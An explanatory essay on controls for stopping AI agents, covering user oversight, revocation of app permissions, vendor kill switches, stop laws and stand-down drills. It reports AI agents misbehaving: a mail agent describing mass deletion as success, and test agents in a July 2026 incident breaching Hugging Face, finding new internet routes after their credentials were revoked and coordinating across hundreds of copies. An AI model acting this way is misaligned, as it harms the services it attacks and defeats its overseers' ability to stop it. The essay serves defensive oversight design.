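If the assistant deletes 400 messages and reports "Inbox tidied", an owner who relies only on its reports has no reason to press any button, however well it works. The agent controls whether the owner finds out about a mistake, and a mistaken agent will probably describe its mistake as a success.

*Calm Agent* (2026), a design paper about agents that work while their users are busy, distinguishes between the agent asking for the user's attention and the user choosing to check on the agent. An agent that asks at the right moments is useful, but the owner shouldn't depend on it to reveal its own faults. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, along with the evidence for them. Such monitoring would help the mail assistant's owner most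 if the evidence came from the mail company's records, because the assistant's own log could be wrong.

Being able to inspect an agent's finished work is often not enough either. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each person received correct code in two tasks, code with an obvious error in two, and code with a hidden error in two. The hidden errors passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had told participants in advance that these checks covered only basic functionality.

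People readily identified the errors that made a check fail. But in the 71 hidden-error tasks with usable results, they found and fixed the error in only 28. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the faulty solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Those who fixed a hidden error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

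Seeing an obvious error seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors right after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A mass deletion is easier to recognise than a subtle programming error, if the owner looks. But participants in this study could see the full code and had a clear reason to check it, while the owner of a mail assistant may see only a one-line summary. The obvious errors show that it would help owners to get a signal from a source other than the agent when something has gone wrong. For example, the mail company could send an alert to the owner's phone after 50 deletions in a minute. The alert shouldn't go by email, because the agent could delete it.

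### When users watch and when they interrupt

An alert is of little use if the owner is asleep with their phone on silent. An agent deleting one message a second could delete 28,800 in eight hours.

Running several agents causes a similar delay during the day. If a user runs ten agents and checks each one every ten minutes, a fault that begins at a random moment will continue for five minutes on average before the user looks, long enough for 300 deletions. With twenty agents and the same number of checks per minute, the average doubles to ten minutes.

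Studies of people interrupting agents mostly cover easier conditions. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. On the 10 tasks that everyone did, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6, and a task lasted just under two minutes.

Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and help the agent with things like awkward menus. Some stopped the agent before it made a mistake they couldn't undo, especially on tasks where it had failed before. Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it, and whether they gave control back. A "hands-off" group rarely intervened, even though the tasks were short and researchers were recording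 them. People who leave an agent running for hours at home would presumably watch it less.

The same researchers trained models to predict when a user will want to intervene, and agents that used the predictions seemed more useful to the people who tried them. But the agent, rather than the user, still decides when to consult the user, and it learned to do so from cases where people noticed a reason to intervene.

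According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, this rises to over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% to 9% of turns, though the figures don't measure how often users failed to interrupt when they should have. Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions beforehand and correct more of them afterwards. That may be reasonable for code they can restore, but a correction may come too late for mail that has been deleted or sent.

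Asking for approval every time isn't a good alternative, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of software practitioners said they pay close attention to permission requests. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give reason to doubt such self-reports, since participants were often confident about work they had checked poorly. *Let the Agent Do It?* also found that people become less involved as their confidence in an agent grows. Yue described the same change in herself, writing that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

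The premise about interests also has limits. Users and developers both want agents that finish the job without constant questions, so both may accept too little checking. A user whose agent sends spam to thousands of strangers also has no personal reason to stop it. Users are well placed to protect themselves, but protecting other people requires someone else who can stop the agent.

An owner should therefore not rely on paying constant attention. They can decide what to do and have the authority to do it, but something else has to alert them, and limits such as the relay's cap of 20 deletions a day have to work while they sleep.

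### What people know about connected apps

Once alerted, the user has to know what the agent can access and where to revoke that access. Two studies of ordinary connected apps suggest that many people don't know this.

For *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked 432 Google users whether they had ever given an outside app access to their accounts. Of these, 214 returned for a second survey and installed a browser extension that read the list of apps connected to their accounts. Of the 95 returning participants who had answered "no" or "unsure" in the first survey, 52 had in fact given an app access.

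In the second survey, 143 people had at least one outside app, and half of them had three or more. Balash and colleagues showed each person up to three of their apps:

- 49% hadn't known that at least one of these apps could access their account data.
- 33% couldn't remember authorising at least one of them.
- 80% said that they rarely or never reviewed the apps with access.
- 43% wanted to remove at least one of the apps once they had seen them.

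Some participants had deleted an app from their phone and believed this also ended its access to their account. Owners of AI agents could easily make the same mistake. Uninstalling the mail assistant from the home computer leaves its permission in place at the mail company.

Many owners of fitness trackers also misjudged how many apps could access their data. *“Revoked just now!” Users’ Behaviors toward Fitness-Data Sharing with Third-Party Applications* (Zufferey, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 628 people in the United States who had shared their tracker data with outside apps. Participants guessed how many apps had access and then checked their settings. About half (49%) had guessed too low, 35% were right and 16% were too high. Most (64%) had never revoked an app's access, and 8% didn't know that they could.

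Nearly two-thirds of participants still let at least one app they no longer actively used access their data. When Zufferey and colleagues asked these people why they hadn't revoked access, about 30% said they were comfortable sharing the data, 29% had forgotten about the app and 27% thought they might use it again. Fewer than 4% described revocation as difficult or a hassle. A simpler revocation button would therefore do little to reduce old permissions. Reminders, or access that expires unless the user renews it, might do more.

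Neither study covered AI agents, and many of the apps were games or fitness programs that could do little harm. People would probably remember an agent that sorts their mail every day better than a game they once connected. But they might forget an agent they tried for a weekend as easily as the game, and the agent's permission to delete mail would be much more dangerous. The participants also came from an online recruitment service, and the group in the Google study was younger than the general population.

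In an emergency, the user has a strong reason to act but may still have to find the right page for the first time. If finding it takes five minutes, the mail assistant can delete another 300 messages.

### Five conditions for a usable control

Each of these problems suggests a condition that a control should meet:

1. *The user can reach it without the agent.* The command must not pass through the agent's software, and the agent must not have a login that lets it reverse the command.
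2. *It comes with a complete list of grants.* A user can't revoke a permission they have forgotten.
3. *One action is enough.* If the assistant can use four services and each takes a minute to find and disconnect, it has up to four minutes in the last one. A single action also leaves less room for mistakes by somebody who is panicking.
4. *The service confirms the result.* The mail company knows whether it will refuse the next request. A message from the agent that it has stopped shows only that it can still send messages. A good confirmation would also list jobs that may still run.
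5. *The agent cannot edit the activity records.* The user needs these to notice a problem in the first place, and afterwards to find out which messages to restore.

The table applies these conditions to Google's page for connected apps, OpenClaw's own controls and the pause button that many commercial agents have.

| Condition | Google's connected-apps page | OpenClaw's own controls | Pause button in a commercial agent |
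|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable without the agent | Yes, unless the agent can use the same Google login | No, they go through the Gateway | Only if the company can stop the session outside the harness |
| Complete list of grants | Only for apps connected to that Google account | No, since the owner may have given access to separate programs such as gog | No, it pauses work and leaves the permissions in place |
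| One action | Yes, for each app | The word "stop", according to the reply to Yue | Yes |
| Confirmation from the service | Yes, the app disappears from Google's own list | No, it comes from the software the user wants to stop | Only from the agent's company, not from the mail service |
| Records the agent cannot edit | Partly | Not if they are files that the agent's account can change | Possibly, if the company keeps them outside the agent's reach |

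Google's page comes closest. Google also lets users limit how long some apps keep their access and notifies users before it ends, which helps with forgotten apps. The page's weakest part is its record of activity. In 2021 it didn't show when an app had last used its access, and participants in Balash and colleagues' study asked for this. According to Tom's Guide's *How to Revoke Google Access for Third-Party Apps*, Google shows when the user installed an app and what kind of information it can access. Neither detail would show what the app had done with that access, such as deleting 400 messages this morning.

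*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents prominently offered ways to control the agent while it works, but few of the systems in the research literature let users change or revoke permissions they had already given. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts interrupting, pausing and taking over among the five most practical forms of human oversight, because they keep the situation from changing faster than a person can correct it. A pause is quick and easy to reverse, so it suits ordinary mistakes, while revocation is better if the user no longer trusts the agent or its software.

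Users can make up for some of the gaps in advance. The mail assistant's owner could write down every service they connect it to, save each company's connected-apps page on their phone, and give the assistant its own login wherever possible. They could then rehearse by using the phone to remove the assistant's mail access and asking it to read the latest message. If it can still read the message, it has another route to the mailbox.

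The list of services is the hardest part to keep up to date, because the permissions are spread over several companies. A single page covering all of them would solve this. It would be much safer if it could only remove permissions, because an intruder could do a lot of damage by granting access but could otherwise only disconnect the owner's apps, which the owner could reconnect at each company. The companies would have to cooperate to build such a page, since each decides how outsiders can revoke access to its service.

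## Service owners, developers and governments as outside controllers

A user can't revoke an agent's access while asleep, and may not want to if the agent harms only strangers. Other parties can also stop an agent. An email provider can refuse its requests, an employer can end its process, the model's developer can cut off its access to the model, and a government can order any of them to act. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face had to respond without knowing whose agents they were, so the attack shows what a service owner can do without the developer's help.

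### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it sees | What it can stop | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service the agent uses | Every request to that service, but usually not the task behind it | Tokens, accounts and requests at that service | The agent's process, and its access to other services |
| The organisation running the agent | The task, the harness's records and traffic on its own network | The process, its credentials and its network access | Work other companies have accepted, and agents it doesn't know about |
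| The model's developer | The text that goes into and out of the models it hosts | Model output, for one customer or for all of them | Scripts the model has already written, and copies of the model on other people's machines |
| The state | What companies report and what inspectors find | The sale or use of a model, through orders and fines | An action that is already under way |

In the mail example, the mail company sees the deletions and the model provider sees the owner's request. Both would benefit from comparing what they know, but they have no routine reason to talk to each other.

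*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by how much common governance the agents have. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs all the agents and can stop any of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, and none of them can control the whole system alone. In *open environments*, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. As agents move from one organisation to the open internet, more of the useful controls belong to other parties.

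The July attack happened in an open environment. OpenAI governed the agents, Hugging Face governed the servers they attacked, and the agents also used accounts at several other companies.

### Who stopped the attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests of how well its models can carry out cyberattacks. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report.

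| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Traced a security alert to one of these tests; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Found that agents had taken over an internal server, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Detected the intrusion, removed the attacker's foothold, replaced credentials and disclosed the attack |
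| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | Both | Compared evidence and linked the attack to OpenAI's agents |

OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected it independently, with software that uses language models to pick out suspicious patterns in security records. The company then used other models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

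OpenAI's alert on 19 July came instead from agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. That activity played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face, and nobody saw a connection at first. While investigating the alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored at a third company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Its own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account, so the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

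Hugging Face had therefore revoked credentials that the agents' developer didn't yet know they had. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. That advice mattered because the agents had used Hugging Face users' tokens that were already exposed online.

In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. The dates support this, because the compromise ended about a week before OpenAI knew about the activity there. Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt machines and revoked credentials, but it lists these steps together, so it is less clear which was decisive. Some of the test runs may also have finished on their own.

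None of this stopped the agents elsewhere. In the Hugging Face incident they used four accounts at four other services, and each service's owner would have had to block them separately. On 19 July, agents again gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems, which only OpenAI could end. On 20 July it blocked the test from running and cut off most of the network access. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the model family most responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and output of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

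### What the separation between the companies contributed

OpenAI had more information than Hugging Face, and had it earlier, but didn't use it to stop the tests permanently. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know in early July how significant the agents' communication with each other was.

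The two companies differed in their interests as well as their equipment. OpenAI had a reason not to stop a run because it wanted its tests to finish, while Hugging Face had no reason to let an intruder continue. A service owner can refuse a stranger's agent without weighing the value of its task. OpenAI's staff may just have misjudged the alert, so this difference doesn't show that they put results ahead of safety.

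The events of early July also show the limits of revoking credentials while agents keep running. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and restricted what they could request from the internal server. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way to reach the internet. Revocation works best against an agent that lacks the time or ability to look for another route.

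Hugging Face still depended partly on AI developers. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models hosted by other companies. Those companies' safety filters blocked the requests because the analysis required sending real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and ran it on its own machines. A service owner who plans to use a hosted model in an emergency should test beforehand whether the provider will allow that use.

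Better communication might also have helped. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on 17 July, but they were discussing OpenAI's data as a Hugging Face customer. If Hugging Face had found the OpenAI server address by then, comparing technical evidence could have revealed the source of the attack three days earlier. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, but the exchange between the two companies connected it to OpenAI.

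OpenAI concludes that organisations need several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. After the incident, it ran its production monitoring system on the records and reports that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The system had not been part of the tests, so it could not flag those actions when they happened.

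### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

Companies that run agents can also buy stop controls. On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike, a US security company, announced its AI Kill Switch as part of Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors agents inside an organisation. According to the company's press release, an administrator can terminate an agent, block it from restarting and cut off its network access. The product logs each action.

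CrowdStrike's product page, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, describes the switch more narrowly, as cutting off access to chosen models and model providers at a gateway. It lists stopping agents by type at the gateway as "coming soon", and the press release says stopping an agent on the computer where it runs will also come soon.

The difference matters to a company with many agents. Suppose 200 agents send requests through the gateway to the same model provider, and one starts deleting customer records. If the company cuts off the provider, all 200 lose access to their model. If it could stop agents by type, and 20 shared the faulty agent's type, only those 20 would stop. The company may hesitate to use the broader control because it would also cut off the 199 other agents.

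Like OpenAI's Control Room, the gateway cut-off doesn't stop scripts the model has already written, and it misses agents that reach a model by another route. Ending the process on the computer would close some of these gaps.

CrowdStrike's controls also run in different trust domains. The gateway can be on another machine, but the sensor, a monitoring program, runs on the same computer as the agent, so an intruder with full control of that computer might disable it. Falcon Guardian can also enforce rules through hooks inside supported agents, such as Claude Code and Codex. A hook provides a detailed view of the agent's instructions, but a fault in the agent's software could affect it.

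A company must find an agent before stopping it. CrowdStrike's page lists discovery on Linux machines, in cloud workloads and in Kubernetes clusters as still to come. OpenAI's test agents ran on Linux machines, so a company with a similar set-up should check what the product covers before relying on it.

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, claims that people building agents had no off button until now. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several other products that can block or suspend agents, including one from Trust3 AI that can act automatically when an agent's security score falls too low. A company representative told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike had no kill switch in early September, at least not in the form customers might expect. CrowdStrike's November press release gives no stopping time to compare with the 35 seconds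 OpenAI claims for Control Room.

### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions and containers

Microsoft proposes to reduce an agent's access step by step. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes three functions the company announced in October:

- *Dynamic Permissions* would give an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task, and never more than its user has. The permissions could shrink or expire as the task changes or ends.
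- *Dynamic Agent Risk* would continuously estimate how dangerous an agent's behaviour is, from signals such as its network activity and signs that it is drifting from its task.
- *Dynamic Conditional Access* would use that estimate to restrict the agent. It could block changes but allow reading, ask for a person's approval, isolate the agent or stop it.

In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its work. The system removes the agent's permission to approve expenses but lets it keep reviewing them. If the risk rises further, the system can isolate or stop the agent. The employee keeps their access throughout because the agent has a separate identity.

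A partial restriction makes false alarms less disruptive, so a company could let software act on weaker evidence. If an alert is wrong, approvals wait for an hour but reviews continue. But several controls would then depend on one risk estimate. An attack that is wrongly estimated to be harmless could pass the identity, network and runtime checks together. This is a common-mode failure even if the three checks run on separate machines.

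Help Net Security gives no release date for these functions. A simpler control, Microsoft Execution Containers, became generally available on 7 October and restricts which files and network addresses an agent can use, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* (2026). The operating system enforces the limits, and the agent can't change its own rights. One type of container gives the agent a separate Windows account, which addresses the problem of a mail assistant sharing its owner's account.

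For now, the agent's developer writes these rules. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that administrators will soon be able to impose their own restrictions on the lightest type of container through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, whatever the developer has allowed. The containers also have a permissive mode that records forbidden operations without blocking them. This mode is useful for finding out what an agent needs, but if a company forgets to switch it off, the container won't prevent harmful operations.

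| Function | Status in early November 2026, according to the vendor or press |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: cutting off chosen models and providers at the gateway | Available |
| CrowdStrike: stopping agents by type at the gateway | Planned |
| CrowdStrike: stopping an agent on the computer where it runs | Planned |
| CrowdStrike: blocking restarts and cutting network access | Announced with the switch, but not in the product page's description of it |
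| Microsoft: execution containers | Available, except for an experimental type that uses small virtual machines |
| Microsoft: administrators' own rules for containers | Planned |
| Microsoft: Dynamic Permissions, Dynamic Agent Risk and Dynamic Conditional Access | Announced, with no date given |

Few companies seem to stop agents automatically. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Of the respondents, 11% said they automatically block an agent that goes beyond its task, 38% said they hold the action until someone approves it, and 24% said they only record it. Waiting for approval can be as safe as blocking if the person reads the request carefully, but recording the action has no effect until someone checks the log.

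### Laws and bills that require a stop control

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use, for example in hiring, credit decisions or critical infrastructure. The people overseeing the system must be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

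The company that provides the system must build in the oversight measures where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it to carry out. That organisation must then assign suitable people to oversee the system. Article 14 doesn't require the stop procedure to work without the system's cooperation, so a button that sends a request to the harness might be enough. An independence rule would have to add that nothing in the agent's trust domain can block the stop, as with the manual emergency stop in a process plant.

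The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, deferred them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they probably won't cover an ordinary home mail assistant. They probably won't cover tests like OpenAI's either, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market.

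In August the EU also gained the power to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). These powers can keep a dangerous model away from customers, but inspectors are unlikely to notice an agent deleting one message a second.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep a technical means of halting them. Lieu's office says developers would have to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend a model. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes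 an "emergency button". Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill this year, but IT Brew still described both bills as proposals in the autumn.

California may set its own rules. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that in September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced systems.

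| Rule or proposal | Who must hold the control | Whether it must be independent of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The provider builds or specifies it, and people at the organisation using the system operate it | Article 14 does not require it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | The developer | Depends on how the law defines the capability to halt a system |
| Senate bill | IT Brew mentions an emergency button but not who would hold it | Depends on how the law defines the button |
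| California's panel | Undecided | Undecided |

A law that requires developers to be able to stop a model does not necessarily require an external defence. A developer could claim to comply because the model's harness obeys a shutdown command. This cooperative stop might fail in the situation that worried the legislators. The law could instead require the developer to show that output stops even when the agent's software ignores the command.

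### The case for a mandatory developer switch

If a new version of a model begins to behave dangerously, a developer that hosts it can stop it with one order for every customer it serves, which no mail company or employer can do. A developer might neglect such a switch if it is expensive and competitors don't have one, so a legal duty to have one would remove some of the commercial pressure. Lieu makes a more immediate argument, pointing out that advanced closed-weight models, which only their developers can run or distribute, have already hacked other companies.

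The July incident supports this case only in part. On 27 June, OpenAI already had the power to stop its own tests but didn't use it, so a law that only required this power would have changed little then. A law might have helped more after 20 July, because OpenAI needed until 29 July to find and stop every version of the model family. A central switch with a complete list of running models might have done this in minutes.

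### Open-weight models and dispersed agents

Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, tells IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the whole internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and to use ordinary security measures against everyone else's.

The objection is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without going through the developer, so the developer can't cut off their access. On 16 July, Hugging Face thought its attacker might be using such a model. If that had been true, the developer could not have stopped the model, but Hugging Face's own revocations and repairs would have worked just the same.

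This objection is a good reason for services to have their own defences, but a weaker reason against requiring a switch for hosted models. It would be decisive against a law that relied on developers alone. But a developer switch can be useful without reaching every agent, just as the mail company's revocation is useful even though it can't protect the calendar. The switch's usefulness depends largely on the share of dangerous agents that use hosted models, which could fall if open-weight models become more capable.

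### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is the easier part, and that the harder part is knowing which one to stop, doing so in time and proving afterwards what it did. This view suits Mitiga's business, but the July timeline partly supports it. Hugging Face knew it was under attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, although it knew they were misbehaving.

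By the end of 27 June, OpenAI had detected suspicious activity and identified the evaluation that caused it, but its staff decided that the run could continue. Better detection might have shown them how serious the problem was, but somebody also needed a rule for when to stop. A simple rule could, for example, require any test whose agents reach a system outside their permitted area to pause until a person has reviewed it.

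### Misuse and wide outages

A switch that can stop every copy of a model can also stop harmless work. IT Brew points out that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that rely on the model, and asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have the authority to order it. If a hospital's stock-keeping agent and a million mail assistants use the same model, stopping the model because of faulty mail assistants would also stop the hospital's agent. A mistaken order or an intruder with access to the switch could also stop it.

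A government that could order a shutdown might use that power against a company or group it dislikes. A developer might use its off switch to pressure a customer. Even a well-meant block can do harm, as Hugging Face found when the model providers' filters stopped its analysis of the attack.

Narrower orders reduce all of these risks. The developer could let one person on duty suspend a single customer's agent immediately, but require two people to approve an order that affects the whole model. The second approval would delay the most powerful order, perhaps by several minutes, but it would prevent many mistakes and make misuse harder. The House bill's options to throttle or suspend a model could also help, because someone who isn't sure could slow an agent down before stopping it. None of this protects against a government that can compel both people to approve, so a shutdown law would need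 outside review, such as a court that examines each order soon afterwards.

The organisation running the agent is probably best placed to stop an individual agent, because it knows what depends on the work. The service owner should still be able to refuse that agent, because the service bears the harm. The developer's switch is better suited to faults in the model itself and to cases where the organisation running the agent can't or won't act. In July OpenAI was both the developer and the organisation running the agents, so nobody between it and Hugging Face could have stopped them.

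### Stand-down drills

Whoever holds a stop control needs to know that it works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. The proposal is aimed especially at buyers in national security and critical infrastructure, who would give agents no access to their systems until the agents had passed the drill.

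The drill should involve agents working as a team, because a test of one agent could easily miss a credential it had passed to another. According to an investigation by the non-profit METR cited in the article, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The article asks buyers to make sure that agents will obey an order to stop, but an agent that obeys in a drill might not obey after a fault. The drill should therefore also test the external control by itself. For a team of mail assistants, it could work like this:

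1. The company gives the agents test mailboxes and a harmless task that includes sharing work and scheduling messages.
2. It changes the harness so that the agents ignore any request to stop.
3. It revokes their access and orders the model provider or gateway to refuse them output.
4. It tries every old token from another machine and confirms that each service refuses it.
5. It checks the services' own records for new activity until the last scheduled message should have gone out.
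6. It compares its list of stopped agents with the model provider's record of which agents are still asking for output.

The wait in the fifth step reveals work that continues after the agent stops, like the hotel booking at midnight. If a service can't show whether any work remains, the company should record the result as unknown, not as a pass. The last step finds agents missing from the company's own list. In July, for example, OpenAI found another running version of the model family six days after all the related work had reportedly stopped.

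A few successful drills are weak evidence of high reliability. If a control passes 20 independent drills without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 attempts would take about 300 drills without a failure. Software can run most of these on test accounts. People should take part in some, because a drill that starts with the stop order doesn't measure how long they take to decide to give it.

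Companies also need to repeat the drills. According to OpenAI's technical report, security gaps often appear after a change that seems unrelated to security, or when several small changes combine. If a new tool gives the mail assistants a second login to the mailbox, last month's successful drill will not have tested that login.
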